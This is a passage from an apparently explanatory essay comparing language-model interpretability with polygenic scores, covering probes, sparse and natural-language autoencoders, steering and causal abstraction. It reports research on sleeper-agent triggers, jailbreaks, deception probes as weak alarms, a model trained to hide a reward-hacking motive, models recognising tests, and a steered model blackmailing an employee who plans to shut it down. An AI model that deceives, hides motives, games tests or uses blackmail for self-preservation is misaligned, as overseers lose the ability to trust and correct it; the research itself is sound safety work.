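Developers can test a model only on the inputs they have, so they may miss rare failures. Suppose a company tries 10,000 independent prompts, drawn at random from ordinary use, and gets no dangerous answers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At a million uses a day, the test result is consistent with up to about 300 dangerous answers a day. Lowering the bound to one a day would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

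The trials also have to be independent. Running 100 prompts 100 times each gives much weaker evidence about other prompts than running 10,000 different prompts once each. Even a good bound no longer applies if the inputs change, for instance when users invent a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) or the company connects the model to new tools. A sleeper agent that misbehaves only when the prompt indicates that the year is 2024 would pass any number of tests whose prompts indicate 2023. Someone who found the trigger in the model's internals could predict the failure before it happened, and this is the best reason to want predictions from internals.

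### Probes on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The 2022 schizophrenia score has an AUROC of about 0.72. A probe can do well on data like its training data by picking up accidental patterns, so testing it on a new distribution, meaning inputs of a different kind, is more useful.

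In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used such a test to compare how well plain probes and sparse autoencoders detected harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2, a chat model with 9 billion weights. They added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and made some harmful-looking prompts innocuous, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The 3,850 test prompts came from different collections than the training prompts, with different jailbreaks and different ways of making harmful-looking prompts innocuous.

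A plain probe on the activations did better on new inputs than probes that used only a few sparse autoencoder features, with an AUROC of about 0.999 on the new distribution. The researchers had expected the reverse, because a probe with few features has fewer chances to learn accidental patterns. A probe that used a single feature couldn't even fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fit it and did well on similar prompts, but they were distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders had also lost relevant information, since a plain probe scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new distribution when it used their reconstruction instead of the original activations.

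Sparse autoencoders did help to clean the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless training prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed such differences before training any probes, so the plain probe benefited too. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods could spot flaws in data about as well.

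Sam Marks of Anthropic objected that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not help a classifier generalise, so the test is weak evidence of whether sparse autoencoders find those concepts. He added that a probe used purely as a classifier shouldn't count as interpretability, because nobody uses the direction it finds. This seems right. The plain probe would make an excellent alarm, but its success shows only that the activations contain information about harmful intent, not what the model does with that information.

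Another reader in the same discussion as Marks suggested that the autoencoder might have found the model's own concept, which could be close to harmful intent without matching people's labels for the prompts. Such a feature would predict the labels less accurately but might predict the model's behaviour better. Smith and colleagues' test can't show whether it does, because a harmful prompt kept its label whether or not Gemma refused it. A test of behaviour would measure how well each method predicts Gemma's refusals.

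Deception seems harder to detect than harmful intent. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five deception probes had an AUROC of 1.000 on data like their training data, but no probe scored above 0.722 on two unfamiliar sets combined. In one set, the honest and deceptive answers were identical and only the instructions differed, as in the training data, and four of the five probes scored above 0.95. In the other, the deception was in the answer itself, and the best score was 0.706. The probes may have learned to detect an instruction to deceive, which would make them of little use against a model that deceives without one. Model size may also matter, since an earlier probe on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.964 on the second set.

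A probe with a high AUROC can still work poorly as an alarm. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsification by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of innocent turns, the probe caught 56.8% of falsifications, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. If the agents took a million innocent turns a day, the stricter setting would raise 10,000 false alarms a day and still miss about four fifths of the falsifications. The agents ran on Google's Gemini, but the researchers got the probe's activations by replaying the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash. The result is evidence that the transcripts contain signs of falsification, but it doesn't show what was happening inside Gemini.

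### Turning activations into words

A probe predicts only the property it was trained on. Verbal descriptions could be more general, and researchers can also score them by prediction. In the method Smith and colleagues describe, one language model writes a description of a feature based on passages that activate it. A model then uses the description to estimate how strongly the feature will respond to new passages, and the score is the correlation between the estimates and the real activations. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this approach in 2023 to describe neurons in GPT-2, an early language model, and Goodfire's researchers later used a version of it.

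An average of these scores can mislead. Imagine an autoencoder with 990 features that are easy to describe, each active on one token in 1,000, and 10 that nobody can describe, each active on half of all tokens. Although 99% of the features have good descriptions, a typical token activates about one of the 990 and five of the other 10, so only about 17% of the activity has a good description. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting an average weighted by how often each feature is active.

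In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that describes whole activations without a fixed list of features. The method starts with two copies of the model being studied. The first, the verbaliser, takes an activation in place of one of its input tokens and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, has only the model's early layers, up to the one the activation came from, and tries to reproduce the activation from the text.

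Training has two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of many passages. The verbaliser learns to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. The second stage uses no summaries. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of an activation h, and the reconstructor turns each into an estimate ĥ. The smaller the squared distance between h and ĥ, the higher the verbaliser's reward. The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that received higher rewards more likely. The reconstructor learns to make better estimates from the same descriptions.

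The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained, as geneticists do for a polygenic score. The share was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of the second.

The second stage does not reward a description for being true or readable. The verbaliser writes readable English because it learned to in the first stage and because a penalty discourages it from drifting far from that style. In some early runs without the first stage, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

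### What the descriptions revealed

The most impressive test was an auditing game, for which researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive. They first gave it documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal the reason. The auditor, an AI agent, won if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting such biases.

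According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new method, and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools but not the new method. This is a real gain, since auditors could rarely find the answer from behaviour alone, but they still failed at least 85% of the time. The method's descriptions helped them find what the model's odd behaviours had in common, but not significantly more of the behaviours themselves. When auditors could search documents from only the first stage of the model's training, a plain search worked well and the descriptions added nothing.

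Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without mentioning it. On a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, Anthropic found such signs in 16% of cases, although the model never said that it suspected a test. It found them in 26% of cases on a popular coding benchmark and in fewer than 1% of real conversations. The signs became rarer when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, as expected if they tracked suspicion of being tested. But they are not a calibrated measure of suspicion, because on a test that tempts the model to blackmail someone, the descriptions indicated suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it. This was apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer.

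### Invented explanations

Some descriptions contain inventions. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and that claims which recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore read the descriptions for themes and try to confirm anything important by other means. However, they could measure the error rate only for claims about the input text, which anyone can check. Nobody knows whether claims about the model's reasoning, which matter most, are wrong more or less often.

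Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the training objective. To reproduce an activation, the reconstructor only needs a text that identifies it, which the text can do without describing it correctly. If everyone at a party believes that the man in the corner is a spy, "the spy" will pick him out even if he is a dentist. They apply this to the findings about tests, arguing that making a prompt more realistic would also weaken a state that merely tracked how artificial the prompt looked, so the experiments don't show that the state is a belief about being tested.

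The first stage of training adds to this worry. Claude wrote the summaries with instructions to focus on what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each passage. The verbaliser learned from these summaries to write as if it were reporting thoughts, even though Claude had seen only the text.

Some evidence suggests that a description can be good enough to identify something without describing it completely. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses earlier work by Chalnev on a very similar method, in which the descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. It reports that linear probes were nevertheless better at classifying the same activations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example from sparse autoencoders. A judge picked the right turn of a conversation out of ten 95% of the time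 using features computed for each token, compared with 74% using features averaged over the whole turn. But when asked which set described the turn more completely, the judge preferred the averaged features 77% of the time.

The most direct evidence that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a better description comes from *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026). Using Qwen3-8B, a small open model, Bazzani and Mossing tracked how useful the descriptions were as training went on. All their measures improved early on. Later, the descriptions became less informative about how the model solved maths problems and about when a book was written, even though the reconstructions were still improving.

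Bazzani and Mossing reduced the invented claims by adding a short final phase in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. A larger share of the checkable claims was then true. When they used these rewards and penalties throughout training, the verbaliser made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague.

In one case, the descriptions revealed more than questioning did. Qwen3-8B was better at judging a writer's age, native language or historical period from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so an auditor with access to a stronger model might not need the descriptions for this.

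### Forecasting what an edit will do

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran the most direct test of prediction. They looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and asked whether interpretability tools help predict how that behaviour would change if someone edited the prompt.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code. A function called randomNum took two numbers, "max" and "min", and in 26 of 30 attempts Gemma gave the wrong answer that the function's result would stay below "max". When the two numbers were renamed "a" and "b" and nothing else was changed, it made this mistake in 1 of 30 attempts. The original names had apparently caused the error.

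An AI investigator ran 10 to 15 such experiments on each behaviour. The researchers turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out claims that fell in between. They measured every answer by running the model, so the scores didn't depend on anyone's opinion of what makes a good explanation.

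A forecaster, Claude Opus 4.8, then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition, it was given only the conversation and the proposed edit. In the other conditions, it could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. It could not run the edited prompt or alter the activations, because that would have amounted to looking up the answer.

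None of the tools helped. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, they changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and settings, and no change was distinguishable from zero. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B and with forecasters from OpenAI and Google. The tools' output changed individual forecasts, but it misled the forecaster about as often as it helped.

The likely reason is that the tools show which concepts are present, while the forecast depends on how one concept affects another. Their output usually mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour. But for claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output described one as causing the other only 0.6% of the time. Bazzani and Mossing found something similar when they used descriptions to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance stopped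 improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

Natural language autoencoders did better in the auditing game than on Gemma's coding mistake, probably because a planted motive stands out. An auditor can look for concepts unrelated to the conversation, such as reward models in a recipe for an omelette. The cause of Gemma's mistake was two words already visible in the text, so there was no unrelated concept to look for.

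Karvonen and colleagues admit that their forecasts have no direct use, because anyone with access to the model could run the edited prompt. They use the test as a stand-in for questions that nobody can check this way, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed an answer. The test covers only behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of attempts, so its results don't apply to failures that happen once in 10,000 uses. It also covers only tools that read activations, so it doesn't show whether a circuit would have helped.

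Defenders of these tools often reply that the tools' real strength is suggesting explanations. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by taking four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used descriptions to find the cause of a behaviour, and giving older Claude models only an account of the behaviour. In each case, the models named the same cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. A tool could still be valuable for choosing between the guesses, but the forecasting test measured that ability.

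When Karvonen and colleagues trained models on thousands of these experiments, the models became much better at predicting their own behaviour, including on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. They came close to Opus 4.8, which had no special training. To test whether this improvement reflected self-knowledge, the researchers also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, which suggests that they had learned from the examples rather than from access to their own internals.

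The best forecasters in this study were therefore opaque networks. They pass the test of predicting new cases, but they don't help a person understand the model unless they can also give sound reasons for their predictions. The researchers trained models to write such reasons, with mixed results. The explanations often misled strong forecasters because they included specific predictions that turned out to be wrong.

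### Whether prediction from internals is possible at all

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 essay, argues that we should expect disappointments like these because a very capable AI acting in a complicated world will probably be computationally irreducible. This means that the only way to learn its future state is to let it run. Astronomers, by contrast, can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every moment in between. Ecologists have argued that ecosystems are irreducible, which would explain why the effects of an invasive species are so hard to foresee. If a capable AI is too, even complete knowledge of its circuits would not let us predict its behaviour any faster than running it in the exact environment in question.

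Broad predictions can still be possible when a system's behaviour is irreducible. Nobody can follow every molecule in a gas, but its pressure and temperature obey a simple law. According to the essay, such predictions will be limited in scope and will usually come from general principles rather than from a system's fine details.

In the discussion that followed, the essayist compared detecting deceptive intent with behavioural genetics. Evolution favoured animals that left many descendants, partly by giving them a drive to have sex. Once people had contraception, they could satisfy that drive without having children. Biologists worked this out almost entirely from behaviour and evolutionary theory. They still know little about which genes produce the drive, and they could not have predicted the effect of contraception by reading the genome. Similarly, researchers who examine a network's internals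 might not foresee how its goals will affect its behaviour in new circumstances. The essayist agreed that networks are far easier to inspect than genomes, but replied that nobody has complete knowledge of the environment in which a model will be used.

A commenter called Erik gave the best reply to *The limited upside of interpretability*. Nobody can predict each move of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, without running it. But someone who roughly understood how it searches ahead for positions it rates as winning could predict that it would beat them at chess. Safety researchers mostly need predictions of this kind. If they found that a model checks whether it is being tested, and that changing the result of that check makes it behave very differently, they would have good reason to expect trouble after release, even if they couldn't say what kind.

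Other commenters thought the argument was too loosely specified to rule out any particular use of interpretability, and this is its main weakness. The argument makes it plausible that the exact course of a model's behaviour is irreducible, but the useful question is which broad facts about that behaviour have shortcuts, and only experiments can answer that. Harmful intent has a shortcut, since a probe using a weighted sum of activations recognised it almost perfectly under jailbreaks it was not trained on. For deception, the same kind of probe scored between about 0.7 and 0.99, depending on the test. Genetics also supports the essay less than the contraception example suggests. Polygenic scores make useful broad predictions from fine details. They often become less accurate in new populations, but geneticists can measure the loss and repair part of it with better data.

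## Summaries of cause and effect that leave the mechanism out

A causal summary describes what would happen if someone changed something, which an accurate forecast doesn't do. The summary can be correct even when nobody knows the steps in between, but it must specify the change. Geneticists can give a precise meaning to changing one letter of DNA, whereas changing a polygenic score can mean many different things. Interpretability researchers face a similar problem, even though they can make almost any change to a network.

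### The average causal effect

Woodward and Kendler define the effect of a SNP through an imaginary experiment. Take one person at the moment of conception, replace a C at one SNP with a G, and leave the rest of the genome and the environment alone. If the person grows taller than they otherwise would have, the SNP is a cause of their height. The same replacement might do nothing for someone with different genes elsewhere, so for a whole population we have to imagine a randomised trial. A coin toss decides whether each embryo gets a G or a C at that position. The average causal effect is then

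ACE = E[Y | everyone gets G] − E[Y | everyone gets C]

where Y is height and E stands for the average across the population.

This average can hide differences between people. If a G adds 4 millimetres to a quarter of people and nothing to the rest, its average causal effect is 1 millimetre. If it adds 2 millimetres to half of people and takes 2 away from the other half, its average causal effect is zero, even though the letter affects everyone.

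The average causal effect is also a total effect, which combines all the routes from the variant to the trait. Suppose a variant adds three weeks of schooling through its effect on brain development. It also makes children more curious, so they read more books, which adds another two weeks. The total effect is five weeks. To measure the three weeks alone, we would have to change the variant while holding the number of books fixed. Someone deciding whether to fund a library needs to know the effect through books, but a GWAS can't separate it from the other effect, even when the SNP is a genuine cause.

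### Siblings as a natural experiment

Nobody can run this trial on people, so geneticists and philosophers argue about whether natural genetic variation can roughly substitute for it. The philosopher Pierrick Bourrat claimed in 2020 that a GWAS comes close, because natural differences at a SNP can stand in for ideal interventions, and larger samples, different populations and better statistics reduce the risk that an association is spurious. Woodward and Kendler reply that correlations support causal conclusions only with further assumptions about what produced them, and that purely statistical corrections for confounding rarely give reliable answers. A larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of a misleading correlation, such as the one between certain SNPs and chopstick use.

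The psychologists James Madole and Paige Harden argued more narrowly in 2022 that comparisons within families can support causal claims. Each parent passes on a random mixture of their two sets of chromosomes, so chance decides which variants a child gets, much as it assigns patients in a randomised trial. Differences in ancestry between families can't explain why one sibling is taller than another.

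Woodward and Kendler accept that such comparisons remove a lot of confounding, but point out that parents pass on DNA in long stretches. Suppose one of a father's two copies of a chromosome carries a letter A that adds 2 millimetres to height and a letter B, farther along, that does nothing. His other copy has neither. If the two positions stay together 90% of the time, then 90% of the children who inherit B also inherit A, compared with 10% of those who don't. On average, the children with B will be 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 millimetres taller, even though B has no effect.

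This objection is weaker when researchers pool thousands of families. In another family, B may sit on the chromosome without A, and the children with B will be shorter. The false effects cancel out unless A and B occur together more often than chance in the whole population. SNPs that are close together do, so researchers still can't tell from a sibling comparison which of several neighbouring SNPs is the cause.

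Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that siblings differ at a huge number of SNPs at once, whereas an ordinary trial tests one treatment. Comparing siblings is like running a trial in which each patient takes a different mix of pills. If the siblings with higher scores stay in school longer, that is good evidence that something in their DNA matters, but it gives little evidence about what. Woodward and Kendler therefore say that a good score "tracks" causes without being one. It predicts the trait because it reflects genetic causes, few of which researchers have identified.

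Sibling comparisons also show how much of a score's success comes from other sources. Woodward and Kendler cite a 2018 study by James Lee and colleagues, in which estimated effects on schooling were 40% lower between siblings than between unrelated people. Variance depends on the square of an effect, so a 40% drop leaves about 0.6² = 36% of the variance, roughly in line with the family studies Gusev cites. In 2022 Laurence Howe and colleagues found smaller estimates within families for height, cognitive ability, depressive symptoms, smoking, age at first birth and number of children. The estimates did not shrink for many traits closer to the body's chemistry, such as LDL cholesterol.

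Lee and colleagues thought that assortative mating might explain only a third of the drop for schooling, and that the rest might reflect how parents bring up their children. Augustine Kong and colleagues measured the parents' contribution. A parent passes on only half of their DNA. The other half can't do anything inside the child, but it can influence how the parent behaves. Kong and colleagues calculated one score from the variants that parents had passed on and another from the variants they hadn't. The second score had about a third of the first one's effect on the child's schooling. Subtracting that effect leaves about two thirds for the direct effect of the child's own DNA. For height and body mass index, the parents' variants mattered only if the child had inherited them.

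The remaining third isn't an effect of the child's DNA, because editing the child's genome would not change the parents. But Kong and colleagues could measure it only by using scores, and this is Woodward and Kendler's best example of a score that helps answer a causal question without being a cause. Researchers can use scores as controls for the same reason. To test whether a new curriculum works, they can compare pupils with similar scores, and it doesn't matter which SNPs in the score are causes. But if the score also reflects environmental influences, controlling for it will remove some of the environmental effect they are trying to measure.

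### What changing a score would do

Suppose a height score contains just two SNPs, each with a weight of 1 millimetre per copy. The counted letter at the first SNP really does add 1 millimetre. The letter at the second does nothing, and has its weight only because it usually lies near a variant that matters. A person starts with one copy of the causal letter and no copies of the marker. Here are three ways to raise their score by 1:

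| Edit at conception | Change in score | Change in height |
|---|---|---|
| Add a copy of the causal letter | +1 | +1 mm |
| Add a copy of the marker | +1 | 0 |
| Add two copies of the marker and remove the causal letter | +1 | −1 mm |

Raising this score by 1 has no single effect. Woodward and Kendler therefore call the effect of changing a score ill defined, and deny that scores are causes. The problem is worse for real scores, which include thousands of SNPs.

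Removing all the markers would solve only part of the problem. If effects added up perfectly, every edit that raised the cleaned-up score by 1 would then change height by the same amount, but the edits could still work through different biological processes and so have different side effects.

Madole and Harden's comparison answers a meaningful question, namely how much taller the sibling with the higher score is on average. That average applies to the mix of differences that meiosis produces between siblings. It would be a bad guide for a clinic that planned to edit a few SNPs, because the clinic would be choosing a different mix.

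### Red hair and stability

A variant can be a cause in Woodward and Kendler's sense and still not be what most people mean by a genetic cause. In 1972 the sociologist Christopher Jencks and colleagues imagined a society that discriminates against children with red hair, feeding them badly and keeping them out of good schools. In that society the genes for red hair are associated with low educational attainment. The link is causal because editing those genes at conception, with the discrimination left in place, would lead to the children getting more schooling.

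In a society that discriminates against red-haired children, genes for red hair are associated with less schooling. The philosophers Ned Block and Gerald Dworkin thought that this couldn't be genuine genetic causation, and Burt classifies such cases as downward causation. Woodward and Kendler answer that discrimination is one link in a causal chain that runs from the genes to red hair to reduced schooling. They seem right, because editing the red-hair genes would change the outcome, whereas editing the chopstick SNPs would not.

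On their account, the example is strange because the effect has very little stability. It would vanish in any society that treated red-haired children like everyone else. The variant behind Huntington's disease, in which a short piece of DNA repeats too many times, is at the other extreme. With enough repeats, a person will eventually develop the disease, whatever their other genes and wherever they live. A variant that made children curious would fall in between, since curious children can find something to learn in many environments. In these terms, genetic determinism is the claim that the effects of genes are very stable, and showing that a gene is a cause does not support it.

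Real genetic effects on schooling also appear to change with society. Woodward and Kendler mention that among white people born early in the twentieth century, genetic scores for schooling predicted education better for men than for women. In later generations the gap closed and then reversed. A plausible explanation is that women's DNA made little difference to their education while schools and universities were keeping most of them out.

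Turkheimer (2019), in *Causation and Mechanism*, draws a different lesson from the red-hair example. Harden had run a poll on whether comparing siblings with different polygenic scores tests the causal effect of genes. Turkheimer replied that genes for red hair would pass both the sibling test and a gene-editing test, so "cause or not" must be the wrong question, or at least not the most important one. He thinks we need some idea of how the gene leads to the behaviour. In his example, one student has higher exam marks than another, and also has richer parents, more schooling and a higher polygenic score. These predictors go together, and nobody can say which explains the marks. If researchers knew that the weaker student had a variant that impaired a particular brain process, they would have grounds for blaming the genes.

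Turkheimer is happy for researchers to use scores as controls in a study of a curriculum, even without a known mechanism. He objects when people use them to make strong claims about human nature, make decisions about individuals or explain differences between groups. Madole and Harden's position is closer to his than the poll suggests. Woodward and Kendler report that Madole and Harden describe most genetic effects on behaviour as "shallow" and "non-uniform", and agree that finding such an effect reveals nothing about its mechanism.

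The two lessons lead to different research. Researchers can test for stability without knowing the mechanism, by checking whether the red-hair effect appears in another country or decade, but they can test only conditions that exist. Someone who knew that the effect came through discrimination could predict what would happen in a society that had never existed, and would know to change the schools rather than the children's DNA.

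### Steering a language model

Researchers can run on a network the kind of experiment that geneticists have to imagine. One of the most striking examples involves Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in 2025. In Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, the model misbehaved 0% of the time. As Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, tells the story, this was too good to be true, because the model had become very good at recognising when it was in a test. The researchers therefore tried to stop it from recognising tests. In outline, the method works like this:

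1. Give the model prompts which say that it is in a test and prompts which say that it is talking to a real user. Record its activations at a chosen layer.
2. Subtract the "real user" activations from the "test" activations. The result is a list of numbers, v, that points from one condition towards the other.
3. Run the model on a test of its behaviour. At the chosen layer, replace each activation h with h − αv, where α sets the strength, and let the later layers carry on as usual.
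4. Count how often the model misbehaves, and compare this with its behaviour without steering and with its behaviour after a push of the same size in a random direction.

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes the intervention as suppressing features that responded to emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. The model then said much less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more, though it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers both "honeypot" scenarios, which test the model by offering it a chance to misbehave, and longer test conversations with an auditor. Anthropic concluded that the model's recognition of tests influences some of its behaviour "even when not explicitly verbalized".

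This causal summary is useful because it let Anthropic see that the 0% was misleading without having to know how the model recognises a test. Nanda draws the broader lesson that subtracting two sets of activations achieved something that years of ambitious reverse engineering had not.

The summary depends on what the direction contains. Prompts about tests may also sound more artificial or formal than prompts about real users. If the direction also included something that supports good behaviour in general, removing it would make the model misbehave for a reason unrelated to tests. Geneticists have a similar worry about what Woodward and Kendler call specificity, the extent to which a cause has one kind of effect rather than many. For example, many of the SNPs linked to one psychiatric disorder are also linked to several others. The steered model talked less about tests, which is evidence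 that the direction did what the researchers intended, but doesn't show that it did nothing else. A good check would be to steer along the same direction in ordinary conversations, where there is no test to recognise, and see whether the model behaves worse there too.

### Directions compared with scores

The effect of steering is in one respect much better defined than the effect of changing a polygenic score, because different edits to the DNA can change the score by 1. The steering vector αv specifies the change to every number in the activation, so two researchers who add it at the same layer and tokens of the same model will get the same result.

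The ambiguity returns when someone describes the change in terms of a concept. Suppose a probe measures how strongly a model represents "this is a test" by adding two numbers in the activation, h₁ + h₂. Suppose also that the model's behaviour depends only on h₁, and that h₂ is merely correlated with h₁. Raising either number by 1 raises the probe's reading by 1, but only raising h₁ changes the behaviour. So "the effect of making the model one unit more suspicious of a test" is as ill defined as the effect of raising a height score by 1, because a probe, like the height score, is a weighted sum of causes and markers.

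A researcher who reports a steering result should name the vector, the layer and the strength, and should be careful about calling the result the effect of a belief. Strength matters because the effect needn't be proportional to it, as Hewitt showed. The prompts matter too, because an effect measured on blackmail scenarios may not hold on other prompts.

### Which features steer behaviour

A feature that responds to a concept does not necessarily affect what the model says about it. In an example Anthropic gave in May 2026, a Claude model was asked for the colour of grass in one word and answered "Green". Two of its features responded to the word "green", appeared in similar contexts and directly promoted similar output words, so they looked almost the same by the usual methods. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

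The researchers found the difference by looking at what each feature influenced in later layers. The effective one fed into features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other fed into features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. So they tried a prompt where the second feature should matter, asking for the hex value of green. The model normally answered 00FF00, but with the second feature suppressed it answered 0000FF, which is blue.

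To test whether this works more generally, they assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group from most to least likely to change the answer. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, 1 means it always came last, and guessing averages 0.5.

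| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
|---|---|
| Passages that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those passages and the output words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those passages and the later features it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With a score of 0.355, the right feature in a group of five would rank between second and third on average, compared with third by guessing. This is a modest gain from a small, preliminary experiment, but the standard way of labelling features was barely better than chance at identifying which ones have an effect. The next step in the path, a small piece of the mechanism, was the best clue.

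Anthropic applied the same idea to emotion concepts, using several features related to desperation. In the test scenario, an AI assistant discovers that an employee plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises this as a test and refuses to blackmail anyone. One of the features influenced later features about acting on desperation, while the others influenced features about only discussing it. The model resorted to blackmail when the researchers amplified the feature linked to acting, but not when they amplified any of the others.

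The desperation result shows that a strong enough push along this direction can cause blackmail in this scenario. It doesn't show that the feature is necessary or sufficient for blackmail. Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. The unsteered model refused to blackmail, so removing the feature couldn't have prevented any, and the rest of the network was still running during steering, so the feature wasn't acting alone. The result also doesn't show whether desperation plays any part when a model commits blackmail without steering, or whether the model feels anything.

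Different causal questions about a model can have different answers. Peter Hase and colleagues found an early example in 2023. They intervened on a language model's activations to find the layers where it seemed to store a fact, but those layers were a poor guide to which layers' weights to edit to change the fact.

### When an algorithm matches a network

A more ambitious kind of causal summary describes a whole network with a simple algorithm. The usual standard is causal abstraction, which requires the algorithm and the network to give the same answer in normal operation. They must also agree under intervention, when we change something in the algorithm and make the matching change in the network.

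In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use the example of a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The task presents two pairs of objects and asks whether the pairs have the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The answer is yes for two squares followed by two stars, and for a square and a circle followed by a star and a moon. It is no for a square and a circle followed by two stars. A natural algorithm works out whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair matches (B₂), then compares B₁ with B₂.

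To test whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers choose the part that they think holds B₁. They run the network on a source input, say a square and a circle followed by two stars, and record that part's activations. Then they run it on a base input, two squares followed by two stars, and paste in the recorded activations. In the algorithm, this swap would change B₁ from "match" to "no match" but leave B₂ alone, so the answer would change from yes to no. If the network's answer changes from yes to no too, the swap counts as a success. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of successes over many pairs of inputs.

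Geiger and colleagues describe a small hand-built network in which two neurons hold B₁. One subtracts the second input from the first, the other subtracts the first from the second, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. The two outputs are equal only when the inputs match. Trained networks are rarely arranged this neatly, so researchers look for a mapping that rewrites the activations in new coordinates, one of which might hold B₁. For a network trained on this task, rotating the coordinates was enough. A program finds the mapping by adjusting it until the swaps give the answers that the algorithm predicts.

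The result of this procedure depends on how complicated the mapping is allowed to be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that with no limit on the mapping, causal abstraction becomes trivial, because any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it. The proof's main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input, that every layer can produce every possible answer, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit. Under these conditions, the mapping can do the algorithm's work itself by identifying the exact inputs from the activations, looking up the answer the algorithm would give after the swap, and supplying activations that produce that answer.

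Sutter and colleagues also showed that computers can find such mappings in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". With a flexible enough mapping, a simple algorithm for this task matched untrained language models with random weights on 100% of swaps. It could also match small trained models that had failed to learn the task, so by this measure a network can implement an algorithm for a task it can't do.

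### Markers in disguise

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations or other linear ones. In the language models that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear mappings did well only after the model had learned the task in training, which is reassuring. But a paper from November 2026 shows that linear mappings can also fail, in a way familiar from genetics.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched a language model for a rule that no competent speaker of English would follow. Under this rule, a masculine subject takes a singular verb ("the man is") and a feminine subject takes a plural one ("the woman are"). The model doesn't follow the rule, but it has one direction that distinguishes men from women and another that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, and a mapping can join the two.

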